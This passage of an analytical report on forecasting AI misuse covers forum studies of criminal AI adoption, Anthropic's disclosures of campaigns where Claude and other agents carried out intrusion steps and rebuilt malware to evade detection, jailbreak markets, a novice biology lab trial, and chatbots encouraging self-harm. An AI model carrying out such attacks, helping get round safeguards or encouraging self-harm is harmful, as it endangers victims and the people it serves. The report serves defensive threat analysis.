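| Personal computers | AIDS disks, 1989 | Ransomware aimed at organisations, from about 2016 | 27 | Payments that are hard to reverse |
| Airliners (American) | Diversion to Cuba, 1961 | Suicide attacks, 2001 | 40 | Trained pilots who were willing to die |
| Dynamite | Insurance fraud, 1875 | Political bombing campaigns, from about 1880 | 5 | Groups seeking political change through bombing |
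| Vehicle bombs | Wall Street, 1920 | Beirut, 1983 | 63 | Drivers who were willing to die, and a well-supplied organisation |

The last column is much more convincing for ransomware than for the other three. Bitcoin did not exist in 1989, so criminals could not have chosen to use it. But people could already learn to fly in 1961, and some people have always been willing to die for a cause. Later, different people wanted to attack, and they had different aims. If a "missing complement" can be a motive as well as a payment system, anyone can find one after the event.

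The gaps in years are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the severity of the worst attack each year were random, with no trend. Over 40 years, there would be a 1 in 40 chance that the worst attack came in the first year, and the average gap between the first year and the worst one would be about 20 years. A long gap therefore does not show that misuse has changed. A change in what attackers do is better evidence. For example, early hijackers demanded flights to Cuba, while later ones destroyed buildings.

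### Crimes that have kept their form

Some crimes have hardly changed. In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a much larger one that never arrives. In the nineteenth century, swindlers sent letters on behalf of a wealthy prisoner in Spain who needed money to get free. Later swindlers made the same kind of offer in "Nigerian letters", sent by post, fax and then email. In 2005 these letters had the highest median loss of any fraud in the FBI's summary, at $5,000. Twenty years later, the FBI's complaint centre still received 7,762 complaints about advance-fee fraud (IC3, 2026).

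Phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone the victim trusts in order to get a password or other private information, has also lasted. It dates from the mid-1990s, when fraudsters pretended to work for the internet provider America Online. In 2025, IC3 received 191,561 complaints about phishing and the closely related practice of spoofing, or faking a sender's identity. That was more than for any other type of crime and more than twice as many as for extortion, which ranked second.

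Neither advance-fee fraud nor phishing is among IC3's ten costliest crimes of 2025, a list led by investment fraud with losses of $8.6 billion. But phishing is often the first step in another crime, and its consequences have grown even though the technique has changed little. A password stolen in 1996 might have given the thief free internet access, while one stolen today might let a ransomware gang into a hospital.

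This makes phishing a good target for long-term defences. An analyst in 2005 who invested in protecting passwords would have reduced several later types of crime without predicting any of them. Defences against a step that many crimes share should stay useful longer than defences against one type of crime.

Advance-fee fraud and phishing worked almost from the start because they depend mainly on people's willingness to trust a plausible message. New technology has made the messages cheaper to send but has given fraudsters no reason to abandon the basic trick. The same may be true of sexual deepfakes. Early ransomware, by contrast, hardly worked, and the criminals who persisted with it had a strong incentive to find what was missing.

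A reasonable hypothesis is that misuse tends to keep its form when it already works and defenders have no good way to stop it. It is more likely to change when offenders are visibly struggling with one step, when defenders block the usual method, or when people with different aims take it up. Threat modelers can look for signs of the first two, but a change of aims is much harder to predict. For example, the FAA's analysts knew a lot about hijacking but misjudged what the next hijackers would want.

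Four cases of change and two of stability are too few to show how often this hypothesis is right, and they were hand-picked, like the stories about radio and the laser. Nobody writes the history of a crime that lacked a complement in 1990 and still lacks it, and there may be many such crimes. If so, a modeller who expected every crime that lacks a complement to grow as ransomware did would usually be wrong.

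Even so, an analyst in 2005 could have used the hypothesis to predict that ransomware would stay rare until victims had a way to pay that no company could block or reverse. The prediction would have been wrong if ransomware had boomed without such a payment method, or if criminals had ignored the method for a long time after it became available.

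## Do attackers face the same delays as firms?

Ransomware gangs had to wait years for a payment method that no company could block, and factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If people who misuse AI face similar delays, today's patterns of misuse may last long enough for an agency to plan around them. Otherwise, the record of early misuse will go out of date much sooner.

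Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will change the economy slowly, but in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat misuse as a separate argument. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because companies must adapt to it, but an attacker can cause harm without that adaptation. They think the damage from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

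Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas see more obstacles. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which they released in March 2026 and later extended, builds on the six-stage model, which treats criminals as entrepreneurs without outside investors. They add that news of what works spreads poorly among criminals, and that the police and the legitimate technology industry both take skilled people away from crime. They therefore expect criminal innovations to mature slowly, and many to fail while they are still small.

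These views conflict less than they seem to. One skilled person can do serious damage with a new method as soon as it becomes available. But the method becomes common only after others hear about it, learn it and find that it pays better than what they already do. Turnover time depends mostly on this slower process. An agency that fears a single severe attack on the payment system also has to consider the lone attacker.

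### What forum users did with AI

Hughes and colleagues used the CrimeBB collection, which holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. They searched it for discussions that mentioned AI and started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025, and found 97,895. They sorted these by topic with software, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. One of the two also looked through more than 20,000 others.

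The researchers chose discussions for close reading in three ways: at random, by topic, and with an AI model that searched for talk of vibe coding. The discussions the model picked were longer and more detailed, but on their own they would have been misleading, because vibe coding was a small part of what people discussed. The random sample was duller but gave a better idea of what forum users were doing.

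On the forums, sellers advertised chatbots that would supposedly help with any crime, and hundreds of people asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who said they had developed one of these products later admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Beginners got more use out of the ready-made scripts already circulating there, because they could not tell when a chatbot's code was wrong. Experienced programmers saved time with chatbots, but often on ordinary software for their day jobs or hobbies.

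Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw. They also found almost no discussion of using AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, to run the routine work of a criminal business.

AI caught on in businesses that already depended on automation. Some forum users filled websites with generated text to attract visitors from search engines and earn money from advertising. Others used AI to run social media bots or to write to the victims of romance scams. These schemes needed large quantities of cheap text and pictures, which AI supplied, and they already had everything else required to put them to use.

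Even so, profits were often disappointing. The websites still needed a lot of manual work, and their owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers thought they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

The safeguards on mainstream AI products also helped. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways of getting round them were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. In 2023 one user charged a dollar for each fake nude image. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track such prices to see how well safeguards work, since people have less reason to pay for something a mainstream product will do.

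They later added discussions up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290, and read 575 of them closely for this update. From January 2026, large numbers of forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Criminals were therefore barely behind firms in adopting a general tool that anyone can subscribe to.

They had more trouble making money from it. Newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results, and a typical poster would announce finished software and then find that nobody wanted to buy it. Some people were now using agents, but mainly for tedious administration and running bots. Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI had not seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026.

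The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from forums that anyone can join. State hackers and well-organised gangs have little reason to discuss their work there, and some communities may have moved to private channels. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had brought large gains, people would be selling tools and guides on the forums, as they did with earlier methods. This is a good argument about methods that are easy to package and sell, but a weaker one about methods that earn more when kept secret.

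For a smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with a security company that monitors criminal forums, including several that admit people only by invitation or after vetting. The company's AI search tool returned 12,707 discussions from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 people, and judged that participants in nearly a third of these discussions showed a high level of technical expertise.

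They still found mostly experimentation. Forum members mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. People had more ideas for using AI in scams than in writing malicious software. In March 2025, members of one of the more exclusive forums asked for a section devoted to AI, and the administrators created one.

Some of the reasons criminals held back would be familiar to any company, such as unreliable code and exaggerated marketing, but others are specific to crime. Forum members worried that AI companies would pass their conversations to the police, and that a tool made by another criminal might secretly send its maker whatever they stole. Criminals can't sue a supplier who cheats them, so they have to rely on reputation, and many of the products on offer were scams. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could slow adoption further by encouraging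 this distrust.

Their sample has its own gaps. They left out discussions of AI-generated sexual images, one of the longest-lasting misuses, because they thought these were of little use for studying how innovations spread among cybercriminals. Some of the posters were probably undercover security analysts, and people with valuable knowledge may have kept it to themselves. The sample also ends in July 2025, a few months before the best-known case of AI-assisted hacking became public.

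### What Anthropic found among its own users

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. The group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It built software that let Claude carry out many of the steps itself and decide what to do next. Claude sometimes made things up, which, as Dupont and colleagues note, made the attackers less effective.

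Anthropic's staff later compared this group with other people who had misused Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker techniques such as stealing passwords or copying data out of a network. They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

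The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Yet the most common techniques barely changed, and the median user sought help with 16 techniques in both halves. Over the whole year, 69% of users used Claude to help prepare tools for an attack, usually malicious software.

The mix of requests shifted modestly. Requests for help with preparing tools fell by 12%, while requests to find out which accounts existed on a network rose by 8.9%. The second kind of request suggests that the user has already broken in. Only 54 of the 832 users had Claude help them move between computers inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

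The espionage group had the maximum risk score of 100, but counting its techniques would not have shown that it was exceptional. It used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, and several low-risk users used more.

The tally missed the difference because it works like a checklist. Suppose one person asks an AI for help with 30 separate steps over several months, trying out each answer before asking for the next. Another sets up an AI that performs the same 30 steps in a row, using each result to choose the next step. Both get 30 ticks, although the second can attack many more targets in the same time. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI that coordinates an attack, so Guru and colleagues could record every technique the group used but not the coordination that made it dangerous.

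This way of working may spread faster among attackers than electric motors did among factories. Factory owners often had to put up a new building to get the full benefit, but attackers can copy the software they need to coordinate the AI once somebody has written it.

Opinions differed on how soon that would happen. In spring 2026 *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, described autonomous AI attacks as "largely aspirational". It treated the November 2025 campaign as an early exception and a recent breach of nine Mexican government agencies as more typical. In that breach, one capable person used AI to work much faster but still directed every stage.

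Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. It reports that the way of working the company had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including spies, criminals and political activists. By then, software that does much of the same coordination was free to download.

The cases vary a good deal. A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and to rebuild any malware that was detectable. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. One criminal group broke into a software company and stole the data of roughly 200 of its customers. In most of the operations, AI agents did much of the work, while people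 chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

The same report weakens the argument that a lack of investment holds criminals back. AI companies have already paid to develop the models, and some attackers use them for free. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month on access stolen from Anthropic's paying customers.

### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic can see what people asked its models to do, which is more than a forum post or news story usually reveals, but it sees only its own users. Dupont and colleagues examined 61 forum discussions of legal AI products, of which 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer would not appear in any company's records.

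This also makes the rise from 33% to 56% hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of it. They also included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and an attacker who works inside a victim's network for days probably leaves more detail than one who asks a few questions. Many forum users moved to Claude from January 2026. If the more capable ones moved first, the share of risky users would have risen without any change in behaviour.

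Guru and colleagues write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a percentage of banned accounts can rise without any increase in attackers. Their score measures how worrying a case is, and they warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and that they are not typical. The cases are good evidence that different sorts of people can now run attacks this way, but we can't reliably estimate from them how many do.

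### Reconciling the two records

The forum studies and Anthropic's reports cover different people. Most forum users are hobbyists, small-time fraudsters and beginners, while Anthropic's selected cases include government spies and experienced extortionists. Anthropic also studied what people did, rather than what they said on forums.

The dates also explain some of the disagreement. Dupont and colleagues stopped collecting data in July 2025, and the main sample in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* ends in December 2025, before most of the cases in the September report. But the later forum sample runs to July 2026 and still shows little disruption, so the dates cannot explain all of it.

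The choice of measure may matter most. Suppose 10,000 beginners try to break into companies with AI, and the number who succeed rises from 10 one year to 50 the next. A researcher reading their forum would see almost all of them fail in both years, while an AI company looking for serious attacks would find five times as many in the second. Both findings would be correct, and an agency would need the first to judge what most criminals will do next year and the second to judge how fast the worst cases are increasing.

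Anthropic and Hughes and colleagues still disagree about skill. Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, while Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly helps people who are already skilled. Guru and colleagues offer some support for Anthropic's view, because they found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). But everyone in their data had done enough to get banned and to leave a detailed trail. Skill may look unimportant in that group for the same reason that height looks unimportant among professional basketball players.

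CSIS takes a position between the two that fits most of the evidence. It cites the security company CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced groups will benefit most from AI. They know enough to spot a model's mistakes, but used to lack the staff to attack many targets at once. Top experts needed the help less, and beginners often cannot use it. One of Anthropic's September cases fits this description well. An espionage group in China that targeted about fifty organisations included two university students, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

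A new way of using AI seems to take about a year or less to spread to other attackers with some skill. Beginners may have to wait until somebody turns the method into a product that works without expert help. The free software that Anthropic describes may become that product, though forum users had been waiting for one since 2023 and had mostly found scams.

### Materials and skill in biology

An attacker can copy software in seconds, but a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect these requirements to hold attackers back even if AI makes the information easier to find. Until recently, hardly any experiments had tested how much AI helps an untrained person in a real laboratory.

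*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

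The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any AI model.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because only nine people succeeded, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

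Their other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

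AI helps much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. AI may help less in the laboratory because work there depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

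A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. Participants had to make some choices on a computer before doing any practical work. The original coding suggested that 56 of the people with AI had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work. In fact, only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and the models had often given bad advice.

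On these figures, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan (41%) succeeded. That probably overestimates the success rate for novices in general, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a new trial might find a larger benefit.

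Some scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that carried out the reanalysis with RAND, doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but it was the task where novices did better than expected, even without AI.

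None of this shows that an untrained person could carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and did not ask them to combine the tasks into one continuous process. A real attacker would have to obtain all the materials and equipment without attracting attention. Better models can correct bad advice within a year, but they help much less with getting access to a laboratory. Practice is also slower, because a failed experiment can waste days of work, while an AI agent can retry a failed intrusion almost at once.

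### How quickly misuse turns over

How long a form of misuse lasts depends on whether one means the aim, the business or the method. Fraudsters have impersonated people for centuries, but their tools may change every year. The estimates below are judgements based on a few cases, and the true figures could easily be half or double those given.

| Misuse and who commits it | What changes | Estimated turnover time | Main evidence |
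|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and sexual deepfakes, by individuals and gangs | The basic trick or abuse | More than 10 years | Advance-fee fraud and phishing have lasted for decades, and sexual deepfakes since 2017 |
| The same | The tools | 1 to 2 years | New models and stronger safeguards |
| Spam websites and bots, by small-time operators | The business | 2 to 4 years | Profits fell as search engines changed and competitors copied one another |
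| Hacking, by spies and skilled criminals | How they use AI | 1 to 2 years | AI-coordinated attacks spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated within ten months |
| Hacking, by beginners | How they use AI | 2 to 4 years | They depend on others to produce a tool that works |
| Extortion, by organised gangs | The type of victim and how they make money | 3 to 6 years | Ransomware gangs moved from home computers to companies |
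| Biological attacks, by people without training | What they still lack | 1 to 2 years for good advice, probably longer for materials and equipment | The 2025 laboratory trial and its reanalysis |

The estimate for skilled hackers is longer than the ten months it took AI-coordinated attacks to spread, because a method can reach every kind of attacker long before most attackers use it. The biological estimates are the least certain. Biological attacks are so rare that no form of them is common, so the table gives the time until an obstacle weakens. A weaker obstacle does not mean that an attack would follow.

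Two outside changes could shorten several of these times. If companies replace their programmers with AI, some of those programmers may turn to crime, which Hughes and colleagues think could become AI's largest effect on cybercrime. Companies also create new targets when they adopt AI systems without securing them properly. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of the forum study, describes this as a more immediate danger than criminals' own use of AI. Some kinds of misuse will therefore arrive only as fast as firms adopt the systems that attackers exploit.

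On these estimates, the agency's course for bank staff should stay useful, because the trick behind the calls is likely to outlast several generations of voice-cloning software. But the way skilled attackers use AI could change at least twice before the back-up payment channel opens, so its designers should not assume that attackers will still be using today's methods.

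## What incident counts measure and what they miss

To notice that attackers have changed their methods, the agency would have to keep watching the records of AI misuse. The simplest thing to watch is the number of incidents, but that number can rise for three reasons. People may be using AI more, each use may be more harmful, or a larger share of the harm may be getting into the records. The three combine in an identity:

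*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm enters the record*

Suppose a database has 100 reports of harm from an AI product in one year and 300 in the next. In the second year, people used the product four times as much, and growing interest from journalists made each harm 1.5 times as likely to be recorded. If the product had remained as harmful per use, these two changes would have raised the count sixfold, to 600. The count was only 300, so the harm per use must have halved. The table shows one set of figures that fits.

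| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| Harms per million uses | 1,000 | 500 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Chance that a harm enters the record | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

Of these figures, the database provides only the number of reports, which tripled. That number is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the product has become safer, because harm per use halved. It also overstates the growth in total harm, which doubled and is the figure needed by someone who has to help the victims.

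### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. For example, a woman might send $5,000 to a caller who uses a clone of her grandson's voice. The first filter is detection, which requires her to find out that her grandson never called. The second is attribution, which requires somebody to realise that the voice came from an AI system and not a human mimic. Then somebody has to record the incident, perhaps at her bank or the local police station, and the record has to survive.

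The fourth filter is disclosure. The record has to reach someone who will report it, and many victims are too embarrassed to talk to a journalist. The fifth is capture. A volunteer or software has to pick up the story for the database. Finally, the story has to fall within the database's scope. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% would get through all six.

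The harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and new, obviously involve AI, and affect English speakers who are willing to complain, such as a fatal crash involving a driverless car. Harms that are slow, thinly spread and hard to trace are the most likely to be missed. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring system that penalises everyone with certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has described the problem.

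They place terrorism-related incidents in between because governments may keep them secret for national security reasons. This matters for threat models because secrecy could keep some of the gravest misuse out of public databases, however common it is.

In some fields, researchers have estimated what share of incidents gets recorded. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator records 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8% of mass-market scam victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

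The difference in reporting rates affects how an analyst should read an increase. Better recording could raise reports of wildlife collisions by only about a tenth, so if reports doubled, collisions must have increased. Fraud complaints could double without any increase in fraud if one victim in ten complained instead of one in twenty.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work out what has changed. The analyst first writes a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure in two periods, using official figures if they exist and otherwise combining partial sources or asking experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should abandon the estimate and say so.

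The directions of the trends in exposure and in the harm rate then produce four possible outcomes:

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: respond urgently | Mitigating: safeguards seem to work, so keep watching |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed | Receding: carry on as before |

A harm is "unclassifiable" if the analyst cannot establish one of the directions. The labels describe direction, not size. The invented product in the first table would count as mitigating even though it had twice as many victims in the second year.

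The method works well when somebody measures both quantities. American regulators require certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance these vehicles drove rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

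Counting incidents works much less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees, which is close to the threat the agency worries about. In yearly reports from the telecommunications company Verizon, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the size of most of the organisations, and its sources change from year to year, so the fall was probably noise. Mengesha and colleagues also had no usable figure for attempted attacks, and they concluded that the threat was unclassifiable.

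They reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes. They thought attempts were probably growing faster than successful frauds, which would mean people were getting better at spotting the scams, but they could not show this. An agency that wants to know whether its fraud warnings work would need to measure attempts, for example by regularly surveying people about how many suspicious calls they had received.

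### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case shows how much a count can differ from the harm it is supposed to measure. They compared 2024 with 2025, counting the conversations about suicide or self-harm between American users and chatbots in which the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it.

A search of the AI Incident Database, with a language model judging each entry, found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model also estimated how many harms each entry covered, and by those estimates the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

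Both entries for 2024 concerned individual suicides. The 12 entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers got harmful answers from chatbots, and three composite entries about general patterns. Two of the composite entries account for almost all of the increase. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The total therefore jumped mainly because two organisations published information about large numbers of users or chatbots.

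The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it can count an article published a week after the first reports as a separate incident. A search for the same harm found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

To estimate the real change, Mengesha and colleagues combined figures on chatbot use with data from OpenAI. The company had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published data on how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those with a bad response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response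 fell from 60% to about 33%.

They classified the harm as mitigating, but without much confidence. After allowing for errors in their estimates, they gave this classification a weight of about 59%, compared with 10% for escalating and 32% for unclassifiable.

Even that estimate may be generous. It assumes that chatbots responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's own measurements of two changes to its models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other company's chatbots as well. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps that are designed to agree with them. If those apps became more dangerous in 2025, the average might not show it. The number of people who hurt themselves may also have changed quite differently from the rate of bad responses.

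Still, the estimate is much more useful than the counts. Matching entries rose sixfold and the assessed number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold, while the best available estimate of bad responses rose about 1.7-fold. An analyst who relied on either count would have concluded that chatbots had become more dangerous per conversation, when they had probably become safer.

### Gaps in the databases

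The editors of these databases know about many of the difficulties. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is often unclear what counts as one incident. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and the database covers all of it in one entry. But it has separate entries for individual crashes involving the same model of car, so the total number of entries has no consistent unit.

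The database also includes harms to society, which its editors say are the hardest cases to analyse or compare with others. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to name anyone the system injured, but it may have damaged public debate.

A harm can also be recorded in a database but hard to find. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025), Theodore Ledford looked for AI incidents that harmed workers. The OECD's monitor had a label for affected workers, which was attached to 600 American incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", read the results, and found 57 that concerned harm to workers.

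The two figures are not comparable, because they cover different periods and more than a third of the OECD's 600 were about future threats. Ledford also suspects that the OECD's monitor over-represents entertainment, because the news covered the Hollywood strikes so heavily. News outlets are less likely to report on a warehouse worker exhausted by algorithm-managed shifts than on a film star whose face a studio wants to copy.

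Incident data on harms to children are similarly skewed. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents involving people under 18, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 cases, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what reaches the public. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never be involved in an event that a newspaper could report. Their coding scheme also included desensitisation, but they found no cases of it.

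Their work also shows that a count of AI incidents includes much besides misuse. They judged malicious use to be the main failure in only 228 of the 1,331 cases. Far more cases involved companies or institutions using AI in unsuitable settings or breaking rules. The exact number is uncertain because the coders agreed only moderately about the type of failure, but an agency interested in criminals would have to set aside a large part of the data.

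Companies' own disclosures fill only some of these gaps. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must warn investors about important risks, and may be liable if the warnings are misleading. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after each one. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company mentioned neither before nor after. Disclosures covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

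The likely reason is that these documents are written for investors. A faulty product can cost its maker money through recalls and lawsuits, while a scam advertised on a social network mostly costs its victims. About 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation were of a type that the company had not disclosed. All 1,901 incidents were already in a public database, so the study cannot show how much the databases miss, but it does show that disclosures to investors would be a poor way to check them. Companies' reports on banned accounts are more informative about misuse.

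### What trends and single cases can still show

Defenders of incident records accept most of these criticisms, but reply that a biased record can still show a trend. If 5% of fraud victims complain every year and complaints double, fraud has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for their own method. A steady bias cancels out when two periods are compared, provided that the analyst measures everything the same way each time.

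The reply depends on the bias being steady, and in AI it often isn't. The FBI, for example, has AI figures only from 2025. Among the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the share involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies rapidly became more willing to name AI risks. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on a few volunteers. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka found that a handful had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted only one. If one of the busiest stopped contributing out of lost interest, the number of recorded incidents might fall even if the harm stayed the same.

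Novelty can also distort a trend. Newspapers are more likely to report the first kidnapping scam that uses a cloned voice than the thousandth, so the recorded number of scams could level off while the actual number is still rising.

However, an analyst does not always need to know the exact chance that an incident is recorded. In the invented example, exposure grew fourfold and reports tripled, so the harm per use must have fallen unless the chance of recording dropped by a quarter or more. If journalists were paying more attention to the product, such a drop would be very unlikely, and the analyst could conclude that the product had become safer.

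A steady bias is more of a problem for ranking different threats. Suppose one in twenty frauds and one in two bank break-ins enter the record. If the agency sees 100 of each, there were really about 2,000 frauds and 200 break-ins. The comparison would be no fairer if these biases stayed the same for decades. The agency can therefore use counts, with some care, to follow one kind of misuse over time, but it should not use them to decide which of two kinds is more common unless it can estimate how much of each goes unrecorded.

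Defenders also point out that one well-documented case can show how a harm happens, even if the database is unrepresentative. Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in that single case, some technical and others in how people and organisations worked. An engineer could use such a list without knowing how many similar crashes there had been.

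Incident records are probably most useful in a threat model for describing how incidents happened. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025, only one case was known, but the description of how the attackers coordinated the AI was a useful warning about what others might soon do. How much detail a record contains depends partly on who investigated. Macrae could draw on official inquiries into the crash, which most AI incidents never receive. Developers or users of the systems have publicly responded to only 5.8% of the incidents added since the AI Incident Database began asking for responses. A typical news story about a scam reports who lost money and how much, but may include little about how the scam worked.

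### What the reporting laws will add

Laws that require reporting could increase the chance that an incident is recorded and keep that chance steadier. Such laws in the European Union, California and New York were at different stages in December 2026.

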